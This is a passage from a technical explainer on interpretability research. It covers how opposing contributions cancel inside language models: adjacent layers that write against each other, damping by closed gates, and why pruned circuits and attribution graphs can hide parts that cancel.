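| Largest absolute scores | Two of −5, three of +4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Largest positive scores | Five of +4 | 20 | 2.0 |
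| Four largest positive, then largest absolute | Four of +4, one of −5 | 11 | 1.1 |

Ranking edges by absolute value selects both negative edges first, which leaves too few places in the circuit for the positive ones. Ignoring the negative edges produces a circuit that does the task far better than the model it is supposed to describe.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) proposed the rule in the last row for a competition on finding circuits. The researcher fills a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores and chooses the rest by absolute value. The competition measured how closely circuits of different sizes reproduced the full model's performance. For this measure, its standard method ranked edges by absolute value.

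On the validation data, the rule brought circuits closer to the model in three of six model-task pairs. In GPT-2 on the names task, the distance fell from 0.041 to 0.022. In Gemma-2 on multiple-choice science questions, it rose from 0.042 to 0.055. Improving only half the pairs is a modest result, because Nikankin and colleagues used the same validation data to choose the share of positive edges for each pair. They then combined the rule with a slower method of assembling the circuit and tested it on new data, where it beat the standard method in four of six cases, by less than 5 percent each time. These results show that selecting edges by magnitude alone can give worse circuits, but they don't establish a reliable replacement.

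Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the signs were stable by recalculating every edge's score on ten random resamples of the prompts. The sign changed between samples for 9.1 percent of edges in GPT-2 on the names task and 6.5 percent in Qwen-2.5 on a multiple-choice task. An unstable sign may be noise, but it can also occur when an edge strongly helps on some prompts and strongly hurts on others.

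Keeping only edges with consistent signs improved the circuits' performance on the task in all six combinations, but moved the circuits further from the full model's behaviour in four of them. In GPT-2, the distance rose from 0.041 to 0.097. The filter may have discarded real opposing effects along with the noise, but Nikankin and colleagues did not examine the discarded edges.

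## Adjacent layers that write against each other

In many language models, each layer partly undoes what the previous layer just added to the residual stream. The layer responds in much the same way to vectors unrelated to the text, so it need not be responding to anything specific in the previous layer's output, such as a mistake.

### The propose-and-reject hypothesis

A layer's write is the vector it adds to the residual stream at one token. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares the writes of different layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine between the writes of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 over about 100,000 tokens in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), but not in GPT-2 or Phi. The writes of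 layers further apart mostly had cosines near zero or above.

If two writes have the same length and a cosine of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first. Their components along the first write's direction are +1 and −0.2, so the cancellation ratio is 1.5. This cancellation is mild, but the cosine is far from chance, since two random vectors in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions have a cosine with a standard deviation of only 0.016.

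Patrawala and colleagues also showed that the later layer responds directly to the earlier one. When they doubled the earlier layer's write in the later layer's input, the later layer opposed it more. When they removed the write, the later layer tended to write in the same direction as the removed write instead.

They suggest that a layer proposes several candidate features, and the next layer uses the context to reject the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. Two observations seemed to fit this idea:

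- Opposition was most common at tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as numbers and punctuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, "202" had an average of 16.7 adjacent pairs of layers with a cosine below −0.1, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability".
- The next layer did not shrink the whole write evenly. Along the directions that made up most of the write, its responses clustered around complete removal and around reinforcement by half.

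Patrawala and colleagues said they had not tested the hypothesis. If it is right, researchers who extract features from a single layer's output may be cataloguing candidates that the next layer removes.

### Attention, co-writing and damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested it by asking whether the opposition depends on what the previous layer wrote. They began by splitting the next layer's output along the previous write, which is itself a net figure. Let v be the previous write, v̂ the unit vector in its direction, a the attention output of the next layer, x the input to that layer's MLP, and m(x) the MLP's output. The three parts, as fractions of the previous write's length, are

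$$A = \frac{\langle \hat v, a\rangle}{\|v\|}, \qquad C = \frac{\langle \hat v, m(x - v)\rangle}{\|v\|}, \qquad D = \frac{\langle \hat v, m(x - v) - m(x)\rangle}{\|v\|}$$

A is what attention writes along v. C, called co-writing, is what the MLP would write along v if v were missing from its input. D, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes along v because v is in its input. The next layer's total write along v is A + C − D. If A = 0, C = 0.2 and D = 0.4, the layer removes a fifth of the previous write, although damping alone would remove two fifths.

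In OLMo-1B, the split shows that co-writing stayed between 0.12 and 0.18 during training while damping grew from almost nothing to 0.30. The cosine between adjacent writes turned negative partway through, shortly before average damping overtook the other two parts. This change of sign didn't require a new process to start at that point, because damping was already growing.

It also helps explain why the opposition is concentrated in adjacent layers, which Patrawala and colleagues had counted as evidence for their hypothesis. MLPs damp a write from two layers back 90 to 95 percent as strongly as one from the previous layer. But the layer in between has usually removed some of that write already, and attention writes more in the direction of what is left, so the total is near zero.

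### Replacing the write with other vectors

If the next layer rejects particular features, it should damp a vector without those features much less. Dam and Gopalakrishnan therefore replaced the previous write with other vectors of the same length, reran the whole next layer, and measured how strongly it damped each replacement. Three of their replacements were:

- a vector pointing in a random direction;
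- a random vector with the same covariance as the previous layer's writes, which lies in the subspace that layer usually writes to but doesn't encode any particular token;
- the previous layer's write from another document.

Llama-3.2-1B illustrates how the results were converted into shares. When the previous layer's write is absent, the next layer writes 0.257 along that write's direction. When the write is present, this falls by 0.502 to −0.245. The layer damps a random direction by 0.429. Damping the real write by the same amount would give 0.257 − 0.429 = −0.172, which is 70 percent of the actual cancellation. Damping it at the rate for the previous layer's usual subspace would give 96 percent, so extra damping of that subspace accounts for 26 percent. The remaining 4 percent is specific to the token's own write.

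The table gives the same split for the nine models with a measurable cancellation. The last three columns are percentages of the net figure:

| Model | Written anyway | Damping | Net | Any direction | Usual subspace | Token's own write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.257 | 0.502 | −0.245 | 70 | 26 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.204 | 0.393 | −0.189 | 57 | 38 | 5 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.183 | 0.355 | −0.172 | 59 | 41 | 0 |
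| Gemma-2B | 0.218 | 0.364 | −0.146 | 55 | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.152 | 0.289 | −0.137 | 69 | 33 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.156 | 0.287 | −0.131 | 59 | 32 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.126 | 0.169 | −0.043 | 40 | 103 | −43 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.128 | 0.168 | −0.040 | 47 | 89 | −36 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.162 | 0.201 | −0.039 | 50 | 105 | −55 |

In the six models that cancel most, 55 to 70 percent of the cancellation comes from damping that any direction receives, 26 to 41 percent from extra damping of the usual subspace, and −2 to 12 percent from damping specific to the token's own write. A negative value means the layer damps the real write less than it damps a typical vector from the same subspace. Results were similar with writes from other documents, which kept 87 to 99 percent of the cancellation in these six models.

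The next layer tends to damp whatever the previous layer usually writes, so the middle share could be called a kind of rejection. But this damping applies equally to every token, so it can't favor "million" over "thousand".

The percentages depend somewhat on how one measures a write. Dam and Gopalakrishnan left out the first token and five residual-stream dimensions that are large at every token, and subtracted each layer's average write. With the unadjusted activations that Patrawala and colleagues used, the share for any direction changed little in five of the six models, but the result for the usual subspace held in only four. It failed in OLMo-1B, for example, where the next layer amplified the random vectors from that subspace.

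Rounding a model's weights provides independent evidence, because the errors it introduces are not something any layer learned to write. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to four bits and compared its activations with the original model's. The change in each layer's output tended to point against the error already in its input. Over the first 48 of the 64 layers, this offset half of the squared error that the layers' own changes would otherwise have added. A model with random weights showed almost no such effect, so training produces it. The effect may well be useful because it keeps small errors from growing.

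### The refutation criterion

Before running the comparison, Dam and Gopalakrishnan specified what would refute their claim that the cancellation is mostly not specific to the write. A model would count against the claim if more than half of its cancellation disappeared at the damping rate for a random direction, or at the rate for typical writes of a layer that shares little of the previous layer's subspace. The claim would fail if at least half of the models, or three of the four that cancel weakly, counted against it.

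The criterion was met through its clause on weakly cancelling models. Of the four such models, TinyLlama-1.1B had no measurable cancellation to divide, and the other three counted against the claim. Llama-3.2-1B also counted against it, with 50.6 percent of its cancellation disappearing at the rate for the other layer's writes, but that brought the total to only four of nine models, which is less than half.

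The weak models fail largely because their net figures are small. Llama-2-7B damps the real write 1.18 times as much as a random direction, close to the 1.17 in Llama-3.2-1B. But damping in Llama-2-7B exceeds what the model writes anyway by only 0.043, so the slightly weaker damping of a random direction reduces the cancellation by 60 percent, compared with 30 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. For Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, the uncertainty range for the random-direction result also includes one half.

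In the original version of the comparison, Mistral-7B fell just short, so the criterion was not met. An internal review then found that the replacements overlapped with the rest of the residual stream differently from the real write. Dam and Gopalakrishnan fixed this and adopted the corrected version after seeing that its results were unfavorable to them.

By Dam and Gopalakrishnan's own standard, the claim does not hold for all these models. A narrower claim survives for the six models that cancel most, where the next layer would produce more than half of the cancellation if it treated the write like a random direction. The weak models don't support propose-and-reject either, because they damp the token's own write less than they damp typical vectors from its subspace. However, Dam and Gopalakrishnan set no rule in advance for that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

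### Harmful and helpful parts of a write

A layer could damp a write at the usual rate overall while damping its harmful parts more than the rest. To check this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan split the MLP's share of the previous write into the contributions of its neurons. They called a contribution harmful if it raised the model's prediction error, or loss, and helpful if it lowered the loss. These labels are gradient estimates, like attribution patching scores, so the researchers tested them by replacing the most harmful 2 percent of contributions with their averages. This lowered the loss, as expected.

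In seven models, the next MLP damped harmful contributions at 0.98 to 1.02 times the rate for helpful ones, so the test found no clear sign that it selectively rejects harmful ones. The test was able to detect such rejection. When an artificial rejector added to the MLP's output removed a quarter of whatever lay along each of the 64 most harmful contributions at a token, the test detected it in all seven models. On the same scale, any rejection in the real MLPs removes at most 0.6 percent of each harmful contribution in six models and at most 6.4 percent in OLMo-1B.

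Another planted rejector removed a quarter of whatever part of a vector lay outside the main directions of the preceding text, and the earlier replacement test clearly detected it in only one of six models. Nearly all of any write, including the token's own, lies outside those directions, so the rejector damped real writes and replacements almost equally. The small token-specific share is therefore weak evidence against rejection based on context.

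A more sensitive test compared contexts where the next token was surprising with contexts where it was predictable. If layers selectively remove writes that fit the context badly, the damping of a write beyond that of a random direction should be larger in surprising contexts. The difference was at most 4 percent of the net cancellation in five models and 10 percent in OLMo-1B. Layers that removed a quarter of the write in the worse-fitting half of contexts would have produced a difference of 100 to 190 percent.

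The two observations behind the original hypothesis also look like weaker evidence for it. Numbers and punctuation cancel more, but in the six models the token-specific share at these tokens was within 6 percentage points of the share at ordinary words. The clusters around removal and reinforcement also appear with another token's write, although the reinforcement cluster is smaller, so the response depends at least somewhat on the token.

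There are other signs of selectivity. In three models, MLPs damped directions for words that didn't fit the context 1.04 to 1.14 times as much as directions for words that did. For a small push at the MLP's input, seven models damped the token's own write 1.11 to 1.48 times as much as a write from another document. Dam and Gopalakrishnan can't yet explain this second result. Some components do suppress particular content, such as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2.

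Selectivity can also build up over many layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed early activations toward directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, then measured the change near the end of the model. Mixtures of two concept directions had less effect than they would if only the overall size of the push mattered. This did not happen with random directions. Models can therefore treat meaningful directions differently from random ones, even if most of the opposition between adjacent layers is generic.

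### Closed gates

In most recent language models, an MLP neuron has a gate. The neuron reads one number from the residual stream with its input weights and another with its gate weights. It passes the gate value through an activation function, multiplies the result by the input reading, and adds that multiple of its output weights to the stream. A common choice of activation function is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

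SiLU falls as low as −0.278 before it returns toward zero, so a gate with a negative value can still be open, though people often think of it as closed. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a weakly negative gate value therefore reverses what a neuron does.

Suppose a neuron's output weights point in the same direction as its input weights, with a length of 0.1. The table shows what it writes along that direction:

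| Gate value | SiLU | Written when the neuron reads +2 | Written when it reads −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +0.73 | +0.146 | −0.146 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.054 | +0.054 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −0.028 | +0.028 |

The neuron amplifies what it reads when its gate is open. When the gate is closed, it writes a small amount in the opposite direction, whether the reading is positive or negative. ReLU would output zero in the last two rows.

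One such neuron removes less than 3 percent of what it reads, but an MLP has thousands, and 62 to 83 percent of the gates are closed at a typical token. Any direction overlaps slightly with many neurons' input weights, so their small responses add up to noticeable damping without any neuron having to detect a mistake.

In ten gated models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that closed neurons with aligned input and output weights account for 71 to 140 percent of the damping of the previous write. The share can exceed 100 percent because damping is a net figure, and open neurons of the same kind offset part of the closed neurons' contribution.

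Closed gates are one source of generic damping, but GPT-2 has no gates. Its damping comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, found many such neurons in ungated models they trained, and showed that the middle layers' outputs oppose their inputs along most directions.

### Removing the negative values

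To test the explanation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the activation function to zero for closed gates, in one MLP at a time. They also trained two models further while gradually phasing out the negative values, and compared them with copies trained on the same text without the change:

| Model and treatment | Damping | Cosine of adjacent writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, original | 0.336 | −0.184 |
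| Negative values zeroed in one MLP | −0.010 | −0.029 |
| Trained further, unchanged | 0.320 | −0.170 |
| Trained further, negative values phased out | −0.002 | +0.021 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 0.497 | −0.222 |
| Negative values zeroed in one MLP | −0.032 | +0.032 |
| Trained further, unchanged | 0.438 | −0.181 |
| Trained further, negative values phased out | −0.079 | +0.148 |

Zeroing the values in one MLP adds little to the earlier result, since closed neurons account for most of the damping. The training experiment is more informative because training could have restored the cancellation through the other neurons but did not.

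Phasing out the negative values also made both models worse at predicting text, so the drop in performance itself might have removed the cancellation. To rule this out for Qwen2.5-0.5B, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained further copies that kept the negative values but limited the positive ones until the loss was about the same. Those copies cancelled even more, with a cosine of −0.218.

The results are less clear for models trained from scratch. In one small design, the normal models cancelled slightly, with cosines of −0.026 to −0.031. Of four models trained without the negative values, three had positive cosines and one still cancelled, with a cosine of −0.022. Neither model in a public pair with 1.3 billion parameters each cancelled, but the one with ReLU gates came closer than the one with SiLU gates. Closed gates therefore explain the cancellation well in existing models that have it, but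 they don't determine whether a new model will develop it.

Patrawala and colleagues also suggested that the opposition explains why steering a model, or changing its behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream, often requires very large vectors. Steering Qwen2.5-0.5B took a smaller vector after Dam and Gopalakrishnan phased out the negative values. But it took a similarly small vector in the copies that kept the negative values and had limited positive values, so Dam and Gopalakrishnan could not attribute the difference to closed gates.

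## Pruned circuits and the parts they leave out

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating every other component at once and checking whether the model still performs the task. This measures only the net effect of the omitted components. If some of them strongly support the right answer and others oppose it just as strongly, the circuit passes even though it leaves out important parts of the computation. Ablating more components can also do less damage. In GPT-2, removing all 144 heads hurt performance less than removing only the 26 in the circuit.

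### Omitted parts that cancel

Suppose a circuit contributes 3 to the logit difference and the model has two other components, which contribute +5 and −5:

| Omitted components removed | Logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 3 |
| Both | 3 |
| Only the +5 component | −2 |
| Only the −5 component | 8 |

Removing both components leaves the score unchanged, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful. Removing only one changes the score by 5, which is more than the circuit's whole contribution. Removing the circuit and keeping everything else doesn't reveal the problem either, because the score falls from 3 to 0 and the circuit looks necessary as well as sufficient.

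If contributions simply add up, removing all the omitted components changes the score by |N|, the absolute value of their net contribution. Removing only the positive ones or only the negative ones, whichever has the larger total effect, causes the largest possible change, (G + |N|)/2, where G is the gross contribution of all the omitted components. Here the two changes are 0 and 5.

An exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence in a circuit chosen at random, but pruning methods search for small circuits that score well. Twenty components have about a million subsets, so if their effects have both signs, the search can often find a subset to leave out whose effects add up to almost any required value. It can also leave out mainly the components that make the right answer less likely. The circuit then outperforms the model, as happens when researchers select only edges with positive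 scores.

### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with mostly zero weights to predict Python code. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and its role is easier to trace. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quote.

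For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it:

1. Assign a number between −1 and 1 to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream.
2. Keep the nodes with positive numbers. Fix the activation of every other node at its average over the training data, for all tokens and prompts.
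3. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. The on-off rule has no useful slope, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.
4. Choose the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

The pruned models were often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted the final logits. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

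Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

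Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits still worked with every other node fixed at its average, and that removing only the circuit's nodes severely harmed performance. The first check is weak evidence because the search optimised for that result. A circuit can pass both checks while omitting strong opposing components, as the example with +5 and −5 shows.

The researchers' best evidence comes from predicting mistakes in the unpruned model. One circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. If the unpruned model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both kinds of input caused errors in the unpruned model, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Cancellation among ablated nodes can't explain these results because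 the test ablated nothing. However, this was one of only three tasks whose circuits the researchers interpreted by hand, and they chose those tasks because they seemed simple.

They also acknowledge that ablation with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They recommend some form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

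### Small circuits that differ from the model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) cites a replication by Drori, which found that pruned circuits can be small and interpretable but unfaithful. Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a name, choosing "him" or "her" for the first of two people, and choosing a question mark or a full stop. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on the two pronoun tasks, but the advantage was less consistent on the punctuation task.

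Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for accuracy above 95 percent, compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the real pronoun task. Nothing would have led the model to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning had evidently assembled a new behaviour from the model's parts.

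Another test examined whether the circuits generalised as the full model did. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by either of two rules: choose the one that matched the first person, or choose the one that didn't match the second. The full model was right on 89 percent of these prompts and on 81 percent of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced circuits with a low enough loss on the original prompts. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right answer almost no probability when both people had the same gender, as expected if they used the second rule.

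The pruned circuits also differed internally from the full models. In one full model, an attention head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the channels it keeps respond almost only to names, so the head has little else to copy. Some nodes also changed roles, such as one that was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.

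These results are good evidence against the circuits as explanations, but they don't show how much of the problem comes from cancellation, because normalisation could also be a cause. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the model's final rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a few weak contributions can look sufficient. Holding the scale at its value in the full model led to much larger circuits. On the task with two people, these larger circuits generalised better in one model and worse in another.

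Drori also set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Circuits found with the original method may therefore be more faithful.

### Choosing which omitted parts to remove

A stricter test of a pruned circuit removes some of the parts the circuit leaves out and keeps the others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It splits the model's weight matrices into 38,912 simple parts, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. About 10,000 of these parts ended up having any effect.

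At each token, a part has an importance g between 0 and 1. During a test, the method multiplies the part by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

A part with g = 1 stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, depending on r. Complete ablation sets r to 0 for every part. A random test draws each r at random, and an adversarial test uses gradient ascent to look for the values of r that change the output the most.

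In the example with +5 and −5, the score is 3 + 5m₁ − 5m₂. An adversary can set m₁ to 0 and m₂ to 1, which lowers the score to −2, so neither part can have an importance of zero. Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly want this outcome. They count two parts as important if both can be removed together but not separately.

They show the difference on the sentence "The princess lost her crown", where the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They pruned the model for this prediction twice, first testing only complete ablation and then testing random and adversarial ablations. The table gives the probability of "her":

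| Treatment of the omitted parts | 6-part circuit | 150-part circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit looks better than the full model until an adversary chooses what to remove. The weakness doesn't show up with random strengths, and pruning with them gave a 14-part circuit whose probability also fell below 0.0005 in the adversarial test.

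Converting these probabilities to log-odds shows strong opposing effects among the omitted parts. The six-part circuit alone has log-odds of 2.1 for "her". Restoring the omitted parts at the adversary's strengths lowers them to −7.6 or less, and restoring the parts fully raises them to 0.3. The first step lowers the log-odds by at least 9.7, and the second raises them by at least 7.9, for a net change of only −1.8. The size of each step depends on the order of the steps because the parts interact.

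Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the six parts are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress computations that would predict other words. The parts form two recognisable pathways, with four carrying information from "princess" to the next word and two responding to the verb "lost". The six also predict "her" with a probability of 0.895 when "lady" replaces "princess". The circuit may therefore describe part of the mechanism correctly but greatly understate how much else is involved.

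A second prompt, where the model must close an angle bracket, shows how complete ablation can hide an essential part. Removing the circuit's layer 1 attention outputs from the full model lowers the probability of the right bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. But removing the same outputs from the circuit leaves the probability at about 1.000 when all the omitted parts are also ablated. When the omitted parts are instead given adversarial strengths, the probability falls to 0.021.

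### Keeping the adversary fair

An unrestricted adversary can also break a good circuit. As with the noisy inputs to a neuron, suppose 1,000 irrelevant parts each add +0.1 or −0.1 to the score at random. An adversary that removes only the positive ones can lower the score by about 50. No ordinary use of the model would produce this pattern.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same strengths for every prompt in a batch. In the example with 1,000 noisy parts, suppose the signs of the noise are independent from one prompt to the next. With 100 prompts, each part's average contribution is typically about 0.01 in size, and the adversary's best single set of strengths lowers the average score by only about 4. With 10,000 prompts, it lowers the average score by about 0.4. Removing a component that contributes +5 on every prompt still lowers the average score by 5, so the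 restriction separates systematic opposition from noise if the batch is large.

Sharing strengths across a batch can't help when researchers prune for a single prompt, as in the sentence about the princess. The main limit there was allowing the adversary only four optimisation steps. Some of the fall below 0.0005 may therefore be noise, which the test can't distinguish from meaningful opposition.

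The result also depends on how long the adversary searches. On a batch of 128 texts, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the resulting output distribution and the full model's (zero means the distributions are identical). The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. They would like more robust decompositions but don't have a rule for how much robustness is enough. As one practical standard, they suggest protecting against the removals that researchers are likely to make when studying or editing the model.

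### How attribution graphs are pruned

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem differently, by ranking parts by gross influence instead of searching for a subset that reproduces the output. Their method first replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to predict the MLP's output using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In their cross-layer transcoders, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

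The replacement isn't perfect. On a sample of ordinary text, the best version for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only half of cases. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as error nodes. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their actual values. The result reproduces the original output exactly, and the input to each feature's nonlinear function becomes a sum of signed edges (ignoring constant terms):

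$$h_t = \sum_s a_s w_{s\to t}$$

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and w is the weight from s to feature t. For example, on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features have positive edges to the logit for "basketball" and negative edges to the logit for "football".

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph in four steps:

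1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide each edge by the total for all edges entering the same node, so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1.
3. Calculate each node's influence on the output by adding up the products of these shares along all paths. If A is the matrix of shares, the total over all path lengths is A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
4. Keep the most influential nodes up to 80 percent of the total influence, then the most influential remaining edges up to 98 percent.

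This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

Taking absolute values before summing keeps opposing paths in the graph. Suppose feature s is the only input to features p and q, which contribute +5 and −5 to the output, while an unrelated feature contributes +1. The net contribution of s is zero, but p and q each have 5/11 of the total absolute contribution, so s has an influence of 10/11 and ranks highly. The thresholds also limit the gross influence of the omitted parts, whereas a search that tests only complete ablation limits just their net effect.

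However, influence measures only relative size, so contributions of +0.05, −0.05 and +0.01 would give the same shares as +5, −5 and +1. To know how strong a cancellation is, a reader also needs the original signed edges.

The influence scores agree reasonably well with interventions. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and how much the second changed when they ablated the first. They kept attention weights fixed in their interventions, so the comparison doesn't test effects that work by changing where the model attends.

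### Cancellations inside nodes and edges

Taking absolute values of edges can't recover contributions that cancelled before the method calculated those edges. Each edge is a sum over all routes through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream, and over all the layers to which a feature writes, so a feature with strong positive and negative routes to another can have only a weak edge to it. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what produced them.

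Grouping features loses more information. Ameisen and colleagues combine features with similar roles into supernodes to make a graph readable. If two features in a supernode have edges of +4 and −4 to the same target, the signed edges add up to zero, while their absolute values add up to 8, which hides the fact that the signs are opposite. The researchers try to avoid this by grouping features whose effects have the same sign, but they group features by hand and describe the process as somewhat subjective.

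Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) measured how much pruning disturbs the exact sums in *DifFRACT*. They trace features in FLUX.1, an image generator where one feature can be active at many positions in the picture. A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes. Combining the copies of each feature across positions reduces this to about 1,000 without changing the total, but they warn that doing so can hide cancellations between positions.

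Pruning with the same thresholds of 80 and 98 percent then removes more than half of the remaining nodes and about 90 percent of the edges, and raises the average relative error in the sums by about 4 percentage points. This small increase suggests that the totals are mostly preserved, but it is a net measure, so dropping edges of +5 and −5 into the same feature would add no error. The thresholds protect against such omissions better than the small error does, because they apply to gross influence.

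### Transcoders that skip a step

A transcoder can also reproduce a model's outputs through a different computation from the model's own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a two-layer network whose workings are known. The network takes four binary inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares the two inputs in each pair, and its second layer combines the results.

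The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and produced the second layer's output directly. A graph built from it would therefore show one step instead of the network's two.

The training objective encourages this shortcut. It penalises active features, but the penalty grows little when a feature that is already active writes to more layers. Using early features to predict later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

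Such a shortcut could remove a cancellation from the graph. In the earlier network d = a + b − ab, input a has a positive direct path and a negative path through the hidden neuron. A transcoder that reproduced d without representing the hidden neuron could show only the net effect of a, and taking absolute values afterwards would not recover the two paths.

The evidence from real language models is preliminary, since nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained jointly but otherwise similarly, had about the same number in every layer. This fits the predicted shortcut but doesn't prove that any particular step is missing.

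### Interference weights

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. Reading the weights directly would give a description that holds for every prompt, but many large weights may have little to do with what the model normally computes. Thousands of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so unrelated features overlap, and one can appear to excite or suppress another. Turner and colleagues call a weight between two features an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

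They studied a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every direct weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million weights. For the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest direct weight to a next token promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other paths outweigh it.

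Turner and colleagues estimated how much removing each weight would change the model's output distribution, then removed the weights with the smallest estimated effects first. Removing 70 percent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Ranking the weights by size worked much worse.

A weight's effects on the loss can also cancel across tokens. It typically helps on some and hurts on others, so its average effect can be small and hard to measure. In a random sample, 47.6 percent of weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 percent of all weights account for 90 percent of the total benefit. That is about 8 million weights, more than the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate ignores interactions between weights.

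One of their examples is a feature that is strongly active only on line breaks, especially in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text, but changes in position have little net effect because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average. Their sum is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30 percent of the input needed to activate the feature. The weights that best explain its behaviour come from line-break and other whitespace tokens, and the largest of these are negative. These negative weights stop the feature from responding to other whitespace in similar code.

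## How to report gross contributions and test a cancellation

The eight cases involve different sums, and only some of the cancellations turned out to be part of how the system works:

| Case | The sum | Hidden by the net figure | How it came to light | A mechanism? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan's credit portfolio | Long and short index positions | Huge holdings in single indices | Losses, once the two sides diverged | Yes, a deliberate hedge that failed |
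| Inputs to one neuron | Upward and downward pushes | Evidence on both sides of a silent neuron | Separate positive and negative scores | Yes in hand-built networks, often unclear in real data |
| Function-vector heads | Effects of 14 attention heads | About half a nat of opposing effects | Removing each group alone | Two real groups, opposed for unknown reasons |
| GPT-2's name circuit | A head's effect and other heads' responses | Most of the strongest name mover's effect | Patching in a second context, joint removals | Partly; much of it was dependence between heads |
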